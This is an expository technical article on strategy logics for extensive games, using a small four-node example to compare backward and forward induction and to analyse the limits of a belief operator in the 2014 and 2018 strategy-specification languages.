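# Specifying and Verifying an Agent's Strategy with Belief Operators and Conditional Moves

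## Games, strategies and beliefs: the background

A strategy specification is a formal statement of how a player in a game chooses moves, and on what grounds. It takes the form of a rule under which the player makes a certain move if the payoffs meet given conditions and the player believes the opponent will act in a given way. Logicians write these rules as formulas so that anyone can work out exactly which behaviour fits them. Ghosh, Meijering and Verbrugge (2014), in *Strategic Reasoning*, presented a language for writing such formulas about games in which players take turns, drawing on work by R. Ramanujam and Sunil Simon on the logic of strategies. A later extension added an operator for belief.

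The practical problem behind this work is how to check whether an agent does what it is supposed to do, and for the stated reason. The agent may be a person, a hand-written program or a trained neural network. Suppose it is supposed to pass up a small sure gain because it expects its opponent to pass one up as well. An observer can see whether the agent passes up the gain, but the reason is harder to check because the same move can come from a different belief or from no belief at all. Stating the problem exactly requires some vocabulary from game theory and from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief.

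### Extensive games and strategies

An extensive game is a game in the form of a tree. Play starts at the root. At each inner node, one player chooses a move from the branches below it. Each leaf ends the game and gives every player a payoff, a number that the player wants to maximize. Different sequences of moves always lead to different nodes, so a node represents a position together with its history. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) covers the simplest class, in which every play ends and the players know all the moves made so far, as well as the whole tree, including each other's payoffs.

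The example from here on is a small invented game with two players, C and P, and four inner nodes. C moves at n1, where a ends the game and b continues it. P moves at n2, where c ends the game and d continues it. C moves again at n3, where e ends the game and f continues it. P moves at n4, where both g and h end the game.

| Moves played | Payoff to C | Payoff to P |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 |
| b, c | 1 | 2 |
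| b, d, e | 2 | 1 |
| b, d, f, g | 1 | 4 |
| b, d, f, h | 4 | 3 |

The payoffs are illustrative, but the tree matches that of the first experimental game in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?* (Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge, 2016). That game goes back to the economist Philip Reny, and the two methods below produce the strategies that the paper reports for it.

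A strategy is a choice of one move at every node where the player could have to move. C has two nodes with two moves at each, and therefore four strategies: ae, af, be and bf. P also has four: cg, ch, dg and dh. The strategy ae includes the move e even though a ends the game at n1, so C will never get to play e. Apt and Simon grant that the standard definition is "overdefined" in this respect, and they describe a slimmer notion, the reduced strategy, which leaves out moves that the player's own earlier moves have made impossible. Under that definition C has only three strategies: a, be and bf. The fuller definition is still the better one here, because whether a was a sensible move depends on what would have happened after b, which depends in part on what C would have done at n3.

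Under this definition, someone who checks a strategy by watching a play sees only the moves along one path. Of the sixteen ways to pair a strategy of C with a strategy of P, eight end immediately with the move a. In those cases, an observer learns nothing about P's strategy and cannot tell whether C's strategy was ae or af.

### Solving the game from the end

Backward induction solves a game from its last moves to its first. Apt and Simon present it as an algorithm that starts at a node whose successors are all leaves. The player who moves there picks a leaf that gives them the highest payoff, and the algorithm records the move. It then copies that leaf's payoffs to the node and deletes the leaves below, so the node becomes a leaf. These steps repeat until only the root remains.

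In the example, the algorithm must start at n4, where P can get 4 from g or 3 from h and picks g. This makes n4 worth 1 to C and 4 to P. At n3, C can get 2 from e or 1 from f, and picks e. At n2, P can get 2 from c or 1 from d, since C would then play e, and picks c. At n1, C can get 3 from a or 1 from b, and picks a. The resulting strategies are ae for C and cg for P, and the game ends after C's first move with payoffs of 3 for C and 1 for P. Both players would do better at h, with payoffs of 4 and 3, but C cannot count on P to choose h at n4.

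Apt and Simon prove that the possible runs of this algorithm yield exactly the subgame perfect equilibria of the game. These are the combinations of strategies in which no player, at any node, could gain by switching to another strategy from there on while the others keep to theirs. Several runs are possible only where a player faces a tie. The solution is unique if each player, at each of their nodes, ranks all the leaves below it without ties. The example narrowly fails this condition because C gets 1 after c and also after g, but the algorithm never compares those two leaves, so the solution is still unique.

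P is to play c at n2 because C, being rational, would play e next. But P gets to move at n2 only if C has just played b, which by the same reasoning was irrational. Backward induction therefore needs the assumption that, whatever has happened, all players go on believing that everybody will be rational from then on. Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge describe this as an optimism that is forever reborn. If P doubts that C will play rationally next, c may no longer be P's best move.

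### Reading the opponent's past move

A player who reasons by forward induction treats a surprising move as evidence. The player tries to see an opponent's past moves as rational and predicts the next ones from that. Perea (2010), in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning*, points out that forward induction has no agreed formal definition, and uses the economist David Pearce's concept of extensive-form rationalizability to represent it. Under this concept, the player asks at each node whether rational opponents could have brought the game there. If they could, the player must believe that the opponents are rational. The player then asks whether opponents who also believe in the rationality of others could have brought the game there, and so on, crediting the opponents with as much rationality as their moves allow.

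The example is easier to follow with C's three reduced strategies set against P's three. Each cell gives C's payoff first.

| | P: c | P: d then g | P: d then h |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: a | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| C: b then e | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| C: b then f | 1, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 3 |

Suppose C has played b, and P is at n2. C's plan was either "b then e" or "b then f". The plan "b then e" earns C at most 2, less than the 3 C would have got from a, so it is not rational whatever C believes about P. The plan "b then f" earns C 4 if P plays d and then h, and 1 otherwise, so it is at least as good as a if C gives "d then h" a probability of two thirds or more. Only "b then f" can be rational, so P expects f. P's best response is d then g, which earns P 4. P's strategy under forward induction is therefore dg.

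P cannot credit C with more than this. A rational P would choose g at n4, so if C hopes for h, C is rational but mistaken about P. If C foresees this reasoning and expects dg, the three plans are worth 3, 2 and 1, and C plays a. The strategies are ae and dg, and the game ends at n1 as before. Pierpaolo Battigalli and others have proved that the two methods lead to the same outcome in every game without relevant ties, the condition given above. The methods differ in the plan they give for a node that neither solution reaches.

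A player who reasons backward treats b as a slip and still expects C to choose sensibly at n3, by playing e. A player who reasons forward treats b as a deliberate choice that shows what C is after, and so expects C to play f. P's best move at n2 depends only on which move P expects, because c guarantees P 2, while d gives P 4 if C plays f and 1 if C plays e.

The move d is better whenever P gives f a probability above one third. Backward induction sets that probability at zero and forward induction sets it at one, but a real player could assign any probability.

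The forward argument depends on the payoff C gave up by not playing a. If we swap C's payoffs after a and e, so that a gives C 2 and e gives C 3, then "b then e" can give C more than a does, and it is C's best plan if C expects P to play d and then g. P can now explain b without supposing that C hopes for a blunder at n4, so P expects e and plays c. Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge use a pair of games related in this way, and in their pair too, the two methods give P different strategies in one game and the same strategy in the other.

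Ghosh, Meijering and Verbrugge record the objection that backward induction ignores information, because it takes no account of which part of the tree play has reached, and that this fits poorly with a broad notion of rationality. The objection is fair, but the forward reading of b requires P to suppose that C thought it at least two thirds likely that P would continue at n2 and then take 3 when 4 was available. Whether that is more believable than C playing b by mistake depends on what P knows about C, which the tree doesn't show. A test of which method P follows has to take place at n2, and play only gets there if C plays b, so experimenters have programmed a computer opponent to open with b.

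### Beliefs

The disagreement at n2 is over what P believes, so "believes" needs a definition too, even in a game of perfect information. Players in such a game know the moves already made, but they may still be uncertain about what the others will do and what the others are thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) concentrates on these two kinds of uncertainty.

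The usual definition of belief goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. It starts from a set of states, each a complete way that things could be. Each player has a belief relation, which links a state to the states that the player treats as possible there. A player believes something at a state if it is true in all the states linked to that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the idea, for the case of knowledge, with Zoe, who cannot see her yard but hears a hen clucking in it. The yard may also contain a dog that never barks, so she considers two states possible, a hen with a dog and a hen without one. There is a hen in both, so she knows that there is a hen, but she does not know whether there is a dog.

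P's situation at n2 is similar. Suppose C will play e in one state and f in another. If P treats only the f-state as possible, P believes that C will play f. If P treats both states as possible, P believes neither that C will play e nor that C will not. In that case P is undecided, and does not satisfy the specification "P believes that C will not play e".

Beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false. In models of knowledge, the actual state is always among those the player treats as possible, so whatever the player knows is true. Models of belief drop this requirement, so P can treat only the f-state as possible when C is about to play e. Logicians usually still require that players treat at least one state as possible, which rules out belief in a contradiction, and that players are aware of what they believe and what they do not. The definition also makes players believe everything that follows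 from their beliefs, which no real person does.

Epistemic game theory, the study of how players' beliefs affect their choices, mostly measures belief by probability, with full belief as probability one. The threshold of one third at n2 refers to a degree of belief short of full belief. Epistemic game theory also allows two states to differ in what the players believe even though every player has the same strategy in both. A model that ruled this out could not distinguish a C who plays b in the hope of h from a C who plays b by mistake.

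### Beliefs about beliefs

To explain b as a hope for h, P has to think about what C thinks about P. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others theory of mind, and grade it by how deeply the attributions nest. Zero-order reasoning is about facts, such as the fact that g gives P a higher payoff than h does. In first-order reasoning, P thinks about C's state of mind, as in "C intends to play f." Second-order reasoning adds another level, as in "C believes that I intend to play h."

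Ghosh, Meijering and Verbrugge match these orders roughly to the depth of nesting in a logical formula. The match is rough because it depends on where the count begins. For example, P's second-order thought in full is "P believes that C believes that P intends to play h", which has two belief operators before the intention, the first of them P's own.

We cannot tell which method P follows from the order of P's reasoning. The argument for c at n2 is "C believes that I will play g, so C will play e", which is also second-order. The two lines of thought differ in what P attributes to C. We also cannot infer from a correct answer that P attributed anything to anyone, since P can reach cg by comparing payoffs three times: 4 with 3 at n4, 2 with 1 at n3, and 2 with 1 at n2.

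## How a strategy formula is built and checked

A player's moves alone do not show how the player chose them, so strategy formulas also give the reasons for moves. The basic unit is the conditional move [ψ ↦ a], which means "where ψ holds, play a". The precondition ψ can refer to payoffs, earlier and later moves, and the player's beliefs. The fullest version of the language, published in 2018, has a belief operator.

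### Preconditions

A precondition is true or false at a node of a model. The model M consists of a game tree with its payoffs, a belief relation for each node where a player moves, and a valuation V, which lists the simple facts, or atoms, that are true at each node. Every model has the atom root, which is true only at the first node, and the atoms turn_C and turn_P, which are true at the nodes where C and P move, respectively. M, s ⊨ ψ means ψ is true at node s of M. The clauses below determine whether any precondition is true, starting from its smallest parts.

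| Formula | Condition for truth at s | In words |
|---|---|---|
| p | p ∈ V(s) | The atom p is on the list for s. |
| u_i = q | U(s, i) = q | s is a leaf, and player i's payoff there is q. |
| r ≤ q | r ≤ q | The number r is at most the number q. |
| ¬ψ | not M, s ⊨ ψ | ψ is false at s. |
| ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂ | M, s ⊨ ψ₁ or M, s ⊨ ψ₂ | At least one of the two is true at s. |
| ⟨a⁺⟩ψ | some s′ has s –a→ s′ and M, s′ ⊨ ψ | Move a is available at s, and ψ is true where it leads. |
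| ⟨a⁻⟩ψ | some s′ has s′ –a→ s and M, s′ ⊨ ψ | Move a led to s, and ψ is true at the node before it. |
| B(i,x)ψ | M has the right game tree, and M, s′ ⊨ ψ for every s′ that i's belief relation for x links to s | Player i believes at node x that ψ. |

The definition needs no separate clause for "and", because ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ is short for ¬(¬ψ₁ ∨ ¬ψ₂). The full belief symbol also includes the name of a game tree, and the belief is false in any model with a different tree. The name can be omitted when there is only one game.

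In the example game, ⟨c⁺⟩(u_P = 2) is true at n2 because c leads from there to a leaf where P's payoff is 2. The formula ⟨d⁺⟩⟨f⁺⟩⟨h⁺⟩(u_C = 4) is also true at n2, but it is false at n1, where nobody can play d. The formula ⟨b⁻⟩⟨a⁺⟩(u_C = 3) is true at n2 because a step back along b and then forward along a ends at a leaf where C's payoff is 3. C gave up this payoff by playing b, and the forward reading of b depends on it. The formula ⟨b⁻⟩root is true only at n2, so it identifies that node.

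The position of a negation changes what a formula means. The formula ⟨d⁺⟩¬e requires that d be available and that e be false afterwards, while ¬⟨d⁺⟩e is true at every node where d is unavailable.

These formulas use the name of a move, e, as an atom. ⟨d⁺⟩e expresses that C will play e after d only if the atom e at n3 means that C does play e there, not just that C could. The tree does not contain C's strategy, so whoever builds the model has to put this fact in the valuation. The published definition does not specify the exact clause for such atoms.

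The belief clause follows Hintikka's definition, except that the states a player considers possible are nodes of the game tree. This restriction limits the beliefs a model can represent.

### From preconditions to sets of strategies

A precondition is true or false, but a strategy formula denotes a set of strategies. For a conditional move of player i, the clause in symbols is:

μ ∈ ⟦[ψ ↦ a]⟧ exactly if, for every node s of i in the tree of μ, M, s ⊨ ψ implies μ(s) = a.

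The tree of μ contains the nodes that play can still reach when i follows μ. In words, the set contains every strategy of player i that makes move a wherever ψ is true, among the nodes that the strategy itself leaves within reach. Where ψ is false, the strategy may make any move. Two operations combine such formulas:

- ⟦η₁ + η₂⟧ = ⟦η₁⟧ ∪ ⟦η₂⟧, the strategies that fit either formula.
- ⟦η₁ · η₂⟧ = ⟦η₁⟧ ∩ ⟦η₂⟧, the strategies that fit both.

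In a finite game, you can compute the set of strategies a formula allows by hand. First check whether ψ is true at each of the player's nodes, then test each strategy against the formula. If ψ is true at n2 and false at n4, then [ψ ↦ d] allows two of P's four strategies, dg and dh. If ψ is false at both nodes, it allows all four.

It matters that ψ is false at n4. The formula [turn_P ↦ d] requires d at both of P's nodes, because turn_P is true at both. The strategies dg and dh fail at n4, where there is no move d, and cg and ch fail at n2, where they choose c, so no strategy satisfies the formula. Preconditions therefore usually include an address, a formula true at only one node. In the next table, at2 stands for ⟨b⁻⟩root, which is true only at n2, and at4 stands for ⟨f⁻⟩turn_C, which is true only at n4.

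| Formula | Strategies of P that fit |
|---|---|
| [at2 ↦ c] | cg, ch |
| [at2 ↦ d] | dg, dh |
| [at4 ↦ g] | cg, ch, dg |
| [at2 ↦ d] · [at4 ↦ g] | dg |
| [at2 ↦ c] + ([at2 ↦ d] · [at4 ↦ g]) | cg, ch, dg |
| [at2 ↦ c] · [at2 ↦ d] | none |

The strategy ch fits [at4 ↦ g] even though it includes the move h. If P plays c at n2, play never reaches n4, so the clause does not apply. For the same reason, both cg and ch fit [at2 ↦ c] · [at4 ↦ g], and no formula can single out cg, the strategy that backward induction gives P. In effect, the language describes reduced strategies.

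### Two formulas for P at n2

Two published formulas describe opposite ways of reasoning at n2. They begin with the same description of the payoffs, written as steps from n2. With the example's numbers, it has five parts:

- α = ⟨d⁺⟩⟨f⁺⟩⟨h⁺⟩(u_C = 4 ∧ u_P = 3)
- β = ⟨d⁺⟩⟨f⁺⟩⟨g⁺⟩(u_C = 1 ∧ u_P = 4)
- γ = ⟨d⁺⟩⟨e⁺⟩(u_C = 2 ∧ u_P = 1)
- δ = ⟨c⁺⟩(u_C = 1 ∧ u_P = 2)
- χ = ⟨b⁻⟩⟨a⁺⟩(u_C = 3 ∧ u_P = 1)

The letter φ stands for all five joined by "and". Two further parts, ψ_P and ψ_C, list how each player's payoffs compare in size. The formulas are then:

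η¹ = [φ ∧ ψ_P ∧ ψ_C ∧ ⟨b⁻⟩root ∧ B(P,n2)⟨d⁺⟩¬e ∧ B(P,n2)⟨d⁺⟩⟨f⁺⟩g ↦ d]

η² = [φ ∧ ψ_P ∧ ψ_C ∧ ⟨b⁻⟩root ∧ B(P,n2)⟨d⁺⟩e ∧ B(P,n2)⟨d⁺⟩⟨f⁺⟩g ↦ c]

Both formulas apply only if the payoffs are those of the example and P is at n2. Both require P to believe that, if play continues through d and f, P will play g. The language can express P's own plan only as a belief about a later move. The formulas differ in P's belief about C. In η¹, P believes that C will not play e after d, and P plays d. In η², which represents backward induction, P believes that C will play e, and P plays c.

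The next table shows what each formula leaves, given that P expects to play g at n4.

| P's belief at n2 about C's next move | η¹ leaves | η² leaves |
|---|---|---|
| C will not play e | dg, dh | all four |
| C will play e | all four | cg, ch |
| Undecided | all four | all four |

The definition allows P to treat no node as possible. In that case, every belief clause is true, both formulas apply, and no strategy satisfies η¹ · η².

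Players of such games have reported reasoning that if the payoffs lead them to believe the opponent would not play e, they play d. The formula η¹ expresses this reasoning, but it joins the payoffs and the belief only with "and", so it does not state that the payoffs are the grounds for the belief. The part χ records that C gave up 3, but nothing connects this with P's belief that C will avoid e. A P who reasons by forward induction therefore fits η¹, but so does a P who thinks that C is a gambler or who has a hunch. The formula η² has a similar gap, because it includes P's belief that C will play e but not P's belief about why C will do so.

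### What it takes to satisfy a formula

Three further points are inferences from the clauses above, and the papers on the language do not argue for them.

An agent that lacks the belief in η¹'s precondition satisfies η¹ automatically. For example, if a program P always plays c and has no beliefs about C, the precondition is false, so P satisfies η¹. P also satisfies η², as would a program that always plays d. Satisfying η¹ therefore establishes very little about an agent unless the precondition is separately shown to be true of it. A stricter formula partly solves this problem. If ψ is the whole precondition of η¹, then η¹ · [at2 ∧ ¬ψ ↦ c] requires d where ψ is true and c where it is false, so a P without the belief can no longer satisfy the formula by playing d. But a tester who sees P play d still needs to know whether P has the belief before concluding that P satisfies the formula.

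An atom that compares payoffs, such as (0 ≤ 2), contains two numbers and mentions no player, leaf or game, so it is true at every node of every model. In the example, both players' payoffs run from 1 to 4, so ψ_P and ψ_C contain exactly the same comparisons, although C and P rank the leaves differently. Only φ captures this difference, because it fixes each payoff exactly. If P's payoff at g rises from 4 to 5, P has stronger reasons to play d, but β becomes false, η¹ no longer applies, and all four strategies remain. Each new set of payoffs therefore needs a new formula. A general rule such as "g gives P at least as much as c" can be written only by listing every pair of payoffs that satisfies it. There are ten such pairs if payoffs are whole numbers from 1 to 4, and infinitely many if they can be arbitrary fractions.

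The set a formula denotes doesn't include reasons for playing a move. If P has the two beliefs in η¹, then η¹ and the bare instruction [at2 ↦ d] both denote the set of dg and dh, so the set doesn't show which formula it came from. The two formulas denote different sets only in models where P's beliefs are different. If P lacks the belief about C, the bare instruction still leaves dg and dh, while η¹ leaves all four strategies. Evidence that P plays d because of the belief therefore has to include something about what P does, or would do, without that belief.

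### The logics of 2008

The conditional move comes from a logic without a belief operator. In *A logical structure for strategies*, Ramanujam and Simon treat strategies as programs that a player builds from small decisions of the form "if this condition holds, make that move". They do this because nobody has a complete strategy in a large game. A chess player follows advice such as "if a pawn can attack two pieces at once, make that move", which applies in many positions but doesn't determine the move in others. A player also knows only part of the opponent's strategy, from the moves so far.

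Preconditions in this logic concern only the present and past. Its most distinctive part is the connective π ⇒ σ, which requires a player to follow σ if all the opponent's moves so far fit π. Ramanujam and Simon illustrate it with a game in which a Runner moves along the edges of a graph toward a goal while a Blocker deletes one edge per turn. The Runner can adopt the rule of moving to a node with several edges if the Blocker has always cut an edge next to the Runner's position.

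A second layer of the logic has formulas for claims about such strategies, for example that σ allows a certain move at the current node, or that a player who follows σ can ensure that an outcome β holds from here on. The axioms include a precise version of automatic satisfaction: at a player's own node, [ψ ↦ a] always allows a, and it allows any other move exactly where ψ is false.

To prove that σ maintains β, one looks for a condition α that implies β. Every move the player makes under σ and every possible move of the opponent must preserve α, and σ must never leave the player without a move before the game ends. Ramanujam and Simon prove that their axiom system is complete, which means that every formula true in all models has a derivation. Their proof constructs a model for any formula that the axioms do not refute.

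A second paper, *Dynamic Logic on Games with Structured Strategies* (Ramanujam and Simon, 2008), pairs each strategy formula with a game. Its statements have the form "in game g, the player has a strategy that fits σ and guarantees γ at every leaf it can lead to". This logic too has a complete axiom system. It is also decidable, meaning that a procedure can determine for any formula whether some model makes it true. The proof shows that any formula with a model has one of at most exponential size, and that the procedure takes at most nondeterministic double exponential time. This guarantees that formulas can be checked in principle but gives little indication of whether checking them is practical.

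The second logic also avoids fixed numbers. Ramanujam and Simon rank each player's possible rewards and assign an atom to each rank. A leaf with a given reward carries the atoms for that rank and all lower ones, so "at least as good" can be expressed as an implication. Combined with the step operators of the later language, this coding would allow one rule for every game with the same scale of rewards: for each rank, if c leads to a leaf with that atom, then playing d, f and g in turn does too.

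The ranks also serve to compare strategies. One formula is better than another if it lets the player guarantee every reward that the other guarantees. By this standard, c is better than d at n2, whatever P believes about C, because c guarantees P a reward of 2 and d guarantees only 1. The move d can be the right choice only if P has a view about what C will do, so the logic needs a way to express expectations.

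### From the opponent's strategy to beliefs

The language of Ghosh and colleagues lets preconditions refer to the future as well as the past, adds the atoms for payoffs, and replaces π ⇒ σ with a new kind of precondition. The formula C?ζ means that C is playing according to the strategy formula ζ. P's rule can then contain a rule for C, which can contain another rule for P, so the definitions of preconditions and strategy formulas refer to each other. In the chapter on the logical structure of strategies, Ramanujam and Simon had already proved that such nesting adds no expressive power as long as it concerns only past moves, because π ⇒ σ can express the same conditions. The 2014 version also covers future moves. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately left out operators for knowledge and belief because the simpler language was enough for their aim of turning formulas into computer models of human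 reasoning.

The meaning of + changed between the logics of 2008 and the later languages. In the 2008 logics, a player satisfies η₁ + η₂ if each move fits one of the two formulas, so the player can follow η₁ at one node and η₂ at the next. In the later languages, the strategy as a whole has to fit one of them. For example, only dg satisfies [⊤ ↦ d] + [⊤ ↦ g] under the older clause, where ⊤ is a formula that is always true, because d is the only permitted move at n2 and g the only one at n4. Under the newer clause, no strategy satisfies it, since neither d nor g is available at both nodes. Ghosh and colleagues adopt an "empty" formula from the older logic, the sum of [⊤ ↦ a] over all moves a, and state that every strategy satisfies it, but dg does not satisfy it under their own clause for +.

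The backward-induction rule for P shows what the belief operator changed. To keep the formulas short, suppose the game starts at n2, so that P moves first. The payoffs stay the same, and χ no longer appears in the formulas.

| | Language of 2014 | Language of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | [(C?[(P?[φ⁰ ↦ g] ∧ φ¹) ↦ e] ∧ φ²) ↦ c] | [(φ³ ∧ B(P,n2)⟨d⁺⟩e ∧ B(P,n2)B(C,n3)⟨f⁺⟩g) ↦ c] |
| Conditions on the game | φ² = α ∧ β ∧ ⟨d⁺⟩⟨f⁺⟩turn_P ∧ (3 ≤ 4); φ¹ = φ² ∧ γ ∧ ⟨d⁺⟩turn_C ∧ (1 ≤ 2); φ⁰ = φ¹ ∧ root ∧ turn_P ∧ δ ∧ (1 ≤ 2) | φ³ = α ∧ β ∧ γ ∧ δ ∧ (3 ≤ 4) ∧ (1 ≤ 2) ∧ root |
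| Intended meaning | P plays c, because C would play e, because P would play g | P plays c if P believes that C will play e and believes that C believes that P will play g |

Written out in full, the older formula has 22 conditions on the game and two nested rules. The newer one has seven conditions and two beliefs, which makes it easier to read.

The two formulas differ in content, though. The clause for C?ζ requires only that some strategy fitting ζ be compatible with play having reached the current node. At n2, C has yet to choose between e and f, so some strategy of C fits "play e at n3" and another fits "play f at n3". The precondition C?ζ is therefore true at n2 for both instructions, so it cannot express that C will play e rather than f, or f rather than e.

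The older formula has another defect if we apply the clauses literally, because all its payoff descriptions start from the root. C's rule includes the condition φ¹, which we evaluate at n3. The first part of φ¹, α, begins with a step along d, but C has no such move. The precondition of C's rule is therefore false at n3, so every strategy of C satisfies the rule. The whole formula then reduces to "given these payoffs, play c", and it would still yield c if we replaced e with f. Starting the payoff descriptions from each player's own node would fix this defect but not the first one. With the belief operator, by contrast, "P believes that C will play e" and "P believes that C will not play e" are different conditions, and they cannot both be true as long as P considers some node possible.

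A drawback of the newer formula is that it takes P's beliefs as given and doesn't explain where they come from, whereas the nested formula was meant to derive C's move from C's payoffs and P's later choice.

### Open questions about the belief language

The 2018 language was introduced with the conjecture that it is generally more succinct than the 2014 language. The example supports this, but a proof would first need a standard for when two formulas express the same rule. The two formulas above allow the same strategies only in models where P has the two beliefs. In a model where P is undecided, the newer formula allows every strategy of P, while the older one still requires c.

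The language also had no axiom system when it appeared, and it was not known how its expressive power compares with that of other logics of belief and strategy. Ghosh and colleagues had already called a sound and complete system an essential next step in 2014. The 2008 proofs do not extend to this language because they cover neither beliefs nor nested rules about future moves. The belief operator adds another difficulty, since its truth depends on whether the tree named in its symbol is the tree of the model, which mixes the notation with what it describes. One suggestion is to define the operator for general classes of games instead of single trees.

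The lack of axioms matters little for any single finite game. A precondition mentions only finitely many atoms and numbers, and a finite tree allows only finitely many valuations and belief relations, so a computer could in principle check whether the precondition holds in every relevant case. Axioms would be needed to prove general laws about strategies and beliefs that hold in all games.

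## What the belief operator can and cannot express on a game tree

The two formulas for P at n2 differ in what P believes about C's next move. Beliefs can be false, so C may play e when P expects f. The belief clause of the 2018 language does not allow this. The proof below is derived from the published clauses but does not appear in the papers on the language.

### Why P cannot be wrong about C's next move

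On the natural reading of the move atoms, the valuation lists e at n3 if C will play e there, and f otherwise. It never lists both, because a strategy has one move for each node.

Let R be the set of nodes that P's belief relation for n2 links to the current node.

1. The formula ⟨d⁺⟩e is true only where d is available and leads to a node with the atom e. Only n2 has a move d, and it leads to n3. So ⟨d⁺⟩e is true at n2 if C will play e, and false at every other node whatever C does.
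2. P believes ⟨d⁺⟩e exactly if it is true at every node in R.
3. If R is empty, P believes ⟨d⁺⟩e trivially, but P then believes ⟨d⁺⟩¬e and everything else as well.
4. If R is not empty, P believes ⟨d⁺⟩e only if R contains n2 alone and C will play e.

The same steps work for ⟨d⁺⟩¬e, which gives the following cases.

| Nodes P treats as possible | If C will play e | If C will play f |
|---|---|---|
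| None | P believes both ⟨d⁺⟩e and ⟨d⁺⟩¬e | P believes both |
| Only n2 | P believes ⟨d⁺⟩e | P believes ⟨d⁺⟩¬e |
| Any set with another node in it | P believes neither | P believes neither |

So as long as P treats some node as possible, P's belief about C's next move is either true or absent. P can be undecided only by treating a node other than n2 as possible, such as n4. Since d is not available at n4, P then does not believe that d is available. The operator can represent doubt and error about which node play has reached, which a player in a game of perfect information always knows, but it cannot represent error about what the opponent will do, or doubt about the opponent's move without doubt about the node.

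This changes the meaning of η¹. If R is not empty, the precondition of η¹ is true only when C will in fact play f and P will play g. The formula then amounts to "if C is going to play f and I am going to play g, play d", which does not cover a P who plays d because of a false expectation. If we choose another valuation, in which C plays e, P's belief changes too.

### The forward-induction story needs two moves at one node

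In the forward reading of b, P plans to play g and thinks that C hopes for h. This thought is not far-fetched. Ghosh and colleagues told the participants in their experiment that the computer plays the best response to the plan it thinks they have. In the 2018 language, the two parts of the story are:

- B(P,n2)⟨d⁺⟩⟨f⁺⟩g, P believes that P will play g after d and f.
- B(P,n2)B(C,n3)⟨f⁺⟩h, P believes that C believes that P will play h after f.

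Suppose both formulas are true at n2 and each player always treats some node as possible. By the argument just given, the first formula requires g to be true at n4. The second requires C to believe ⟨f⁺⟩h. Only n3 has a move f, and it leads to n4, so h must also be true at n4. But P will make only one move at n4, so g and h cannot both be true there. The two beliefs are therefore incompatible, although the situation they describe is coherent.

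One of the published formulas, meant for a player with second-order theory of mind, combines B(P,n2)⟨d⁺⟩¬e with B(P,n2)B(C,n3)⟨f⁺⟩h and prescribes d. By the same argument, its precondition is true only if P will play h. The formula therefore describes a P who would take a payoff of 3 when 4 is available, and it excludes a P who believes that C expects h but intends to play something else.

### Other readings of a move atom

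An atom e could instead mean that e is available at the node, or that e is the move that has just led to it. Both readings avoid the contradiction at n4, but neither lets e express a prediction.

| Reading of e | ⟨d⁺⟩e at n2 | ⟨d⁺⟩¬e at n2 | Effect on the formulas for P |
|---|---|---|---|
| C will play e | True if C will play e | True if C will play f | P's beliefs about the move are never false |
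| e is available | Always true | Always false | η¹ never applies |
| e has just led here | Always false | Always true | Neither η¹ nor η² applies |

If the atom means that a move is available, P believes both that C can play e and that C can play f, and nothing distinguishes a P who expects e from one who expects f. The formula η² then applies whenever P is sure of being at n2, so it prescribes c even to a P who expects f.

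If the atom stands for the last move, ⟨d⁺⟩e is false because the move that leads to n3 is d, not e. For the same reason, g is false at n4, so the belief about g that both formulas contain is also false. Rewriting the prediction as ⟨d⁺⟩⟨e⁺⟩e doesn't help, because e is always true after a step along e. This reading adds nothing to the language, which can already describe the last move with ⟨e⁻⟩.

A modeller could also use the atom e at n3 to record what P expects C to do. P's expectation could then be false, but the belief operator would be redundant because the atom would already encode the belief. C's own view of n3 would need a second atom, and P's view of C's view would need a third.

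### States that contain whole strategies

P has to compare a case in which C plays e at n3 with one in which C plays f. These cases are two valuations of the same tree, but each belief relation applies only within its own valuation.

The 2018 models are adapted from Giacomo Bonanno's 2007 temporal belief revision frames, which do not have this limit. Bonanno's frames contain a branching set of instants and a separate set of states. Each instant has its own belief relation between states, and a formula is true or false at a state-instant pair. Two states can therefore differ in what happens later even at the same instant. The 2018 language has one belief relation for each node, but the relation is between nodes, so a node has to serve as both an instant and a state.

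Epistemic game theory separates the two by including a whole strategy for every player in each state. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) sets out a logic of this kind. One atom is true at a state if a given player follows a given strategy there, and another is true if the player's strategy is a best response to the player's beliefs. Players believe whatever they assign probability one, and are always certain of their own strategy and beliefs.

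We can carry this over to the game tree by evaluating formulas at a pair (w, s) of a state and a node. Two clauses change:

- A move atom is true at (w, s) if the strategy that w gives to the player at s makes that move at s.
- B(i,x)ψ is true at (w, s) if ψ is true at (w′, x) for every state w′ that player i treats as possible at w.

The example needs only two states.

| State | C's strategy | P's strategy | C treats as possible | P treats as possible |
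|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | bf | dg | w2 | w1 |
| w2 | bf | dh | w2 | w2 |

Let w1 be the actual state. The entries for w2 follow from the rule that players are certain of their own strategies and beliefs. C must have the same beliefs in w2 as in w1, and P, who plays dh in w2, cannot consider w1 possible there. The beliefs at w1 are then as follows.

| Belief at w1 | Check |
|---|---|
| P believes that C will play f after d | P's only state is w1, where C plays bf |
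| P believes that P will play g | In w1, P plays dg |
| C believes that P will play d and then h | C's only state is w2, where P plays dh |
| P believes that C believes that P will play h | In w1, C's only state is w2, where P plays dh |

C's belief is false, and P's beliefs are all true. The move atoms g and h no longer conflict at n4, because g is true at (w1, n4) and h is true at (w2, n4).

Each player's plan is also the best one given that player's beliefs. C expects P to play dh, so C's best plan is bf, which yields 4, while a yields 3 and "b then e" yields 2. P expects C to play bf, so P's best plan is dg, which yields 4, while dh yields 3 and c yields 2. The plans remain best at the later nodes. At n3, C expects 4 from f and 2 from e, and at n4, P expects 4 from g and 3 from h. The game ends after P plays g, with 1 for C and 4 for P.

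In w2, P plays dh against bf and gets 3 instead of 4, so P is irrational there. At w1, P therefore believes that C is rational and that C believes P is irrational. This matches the informal forward argument. dg now satisfies both η¹ and the second-order formula, and the preconditions of both are true.

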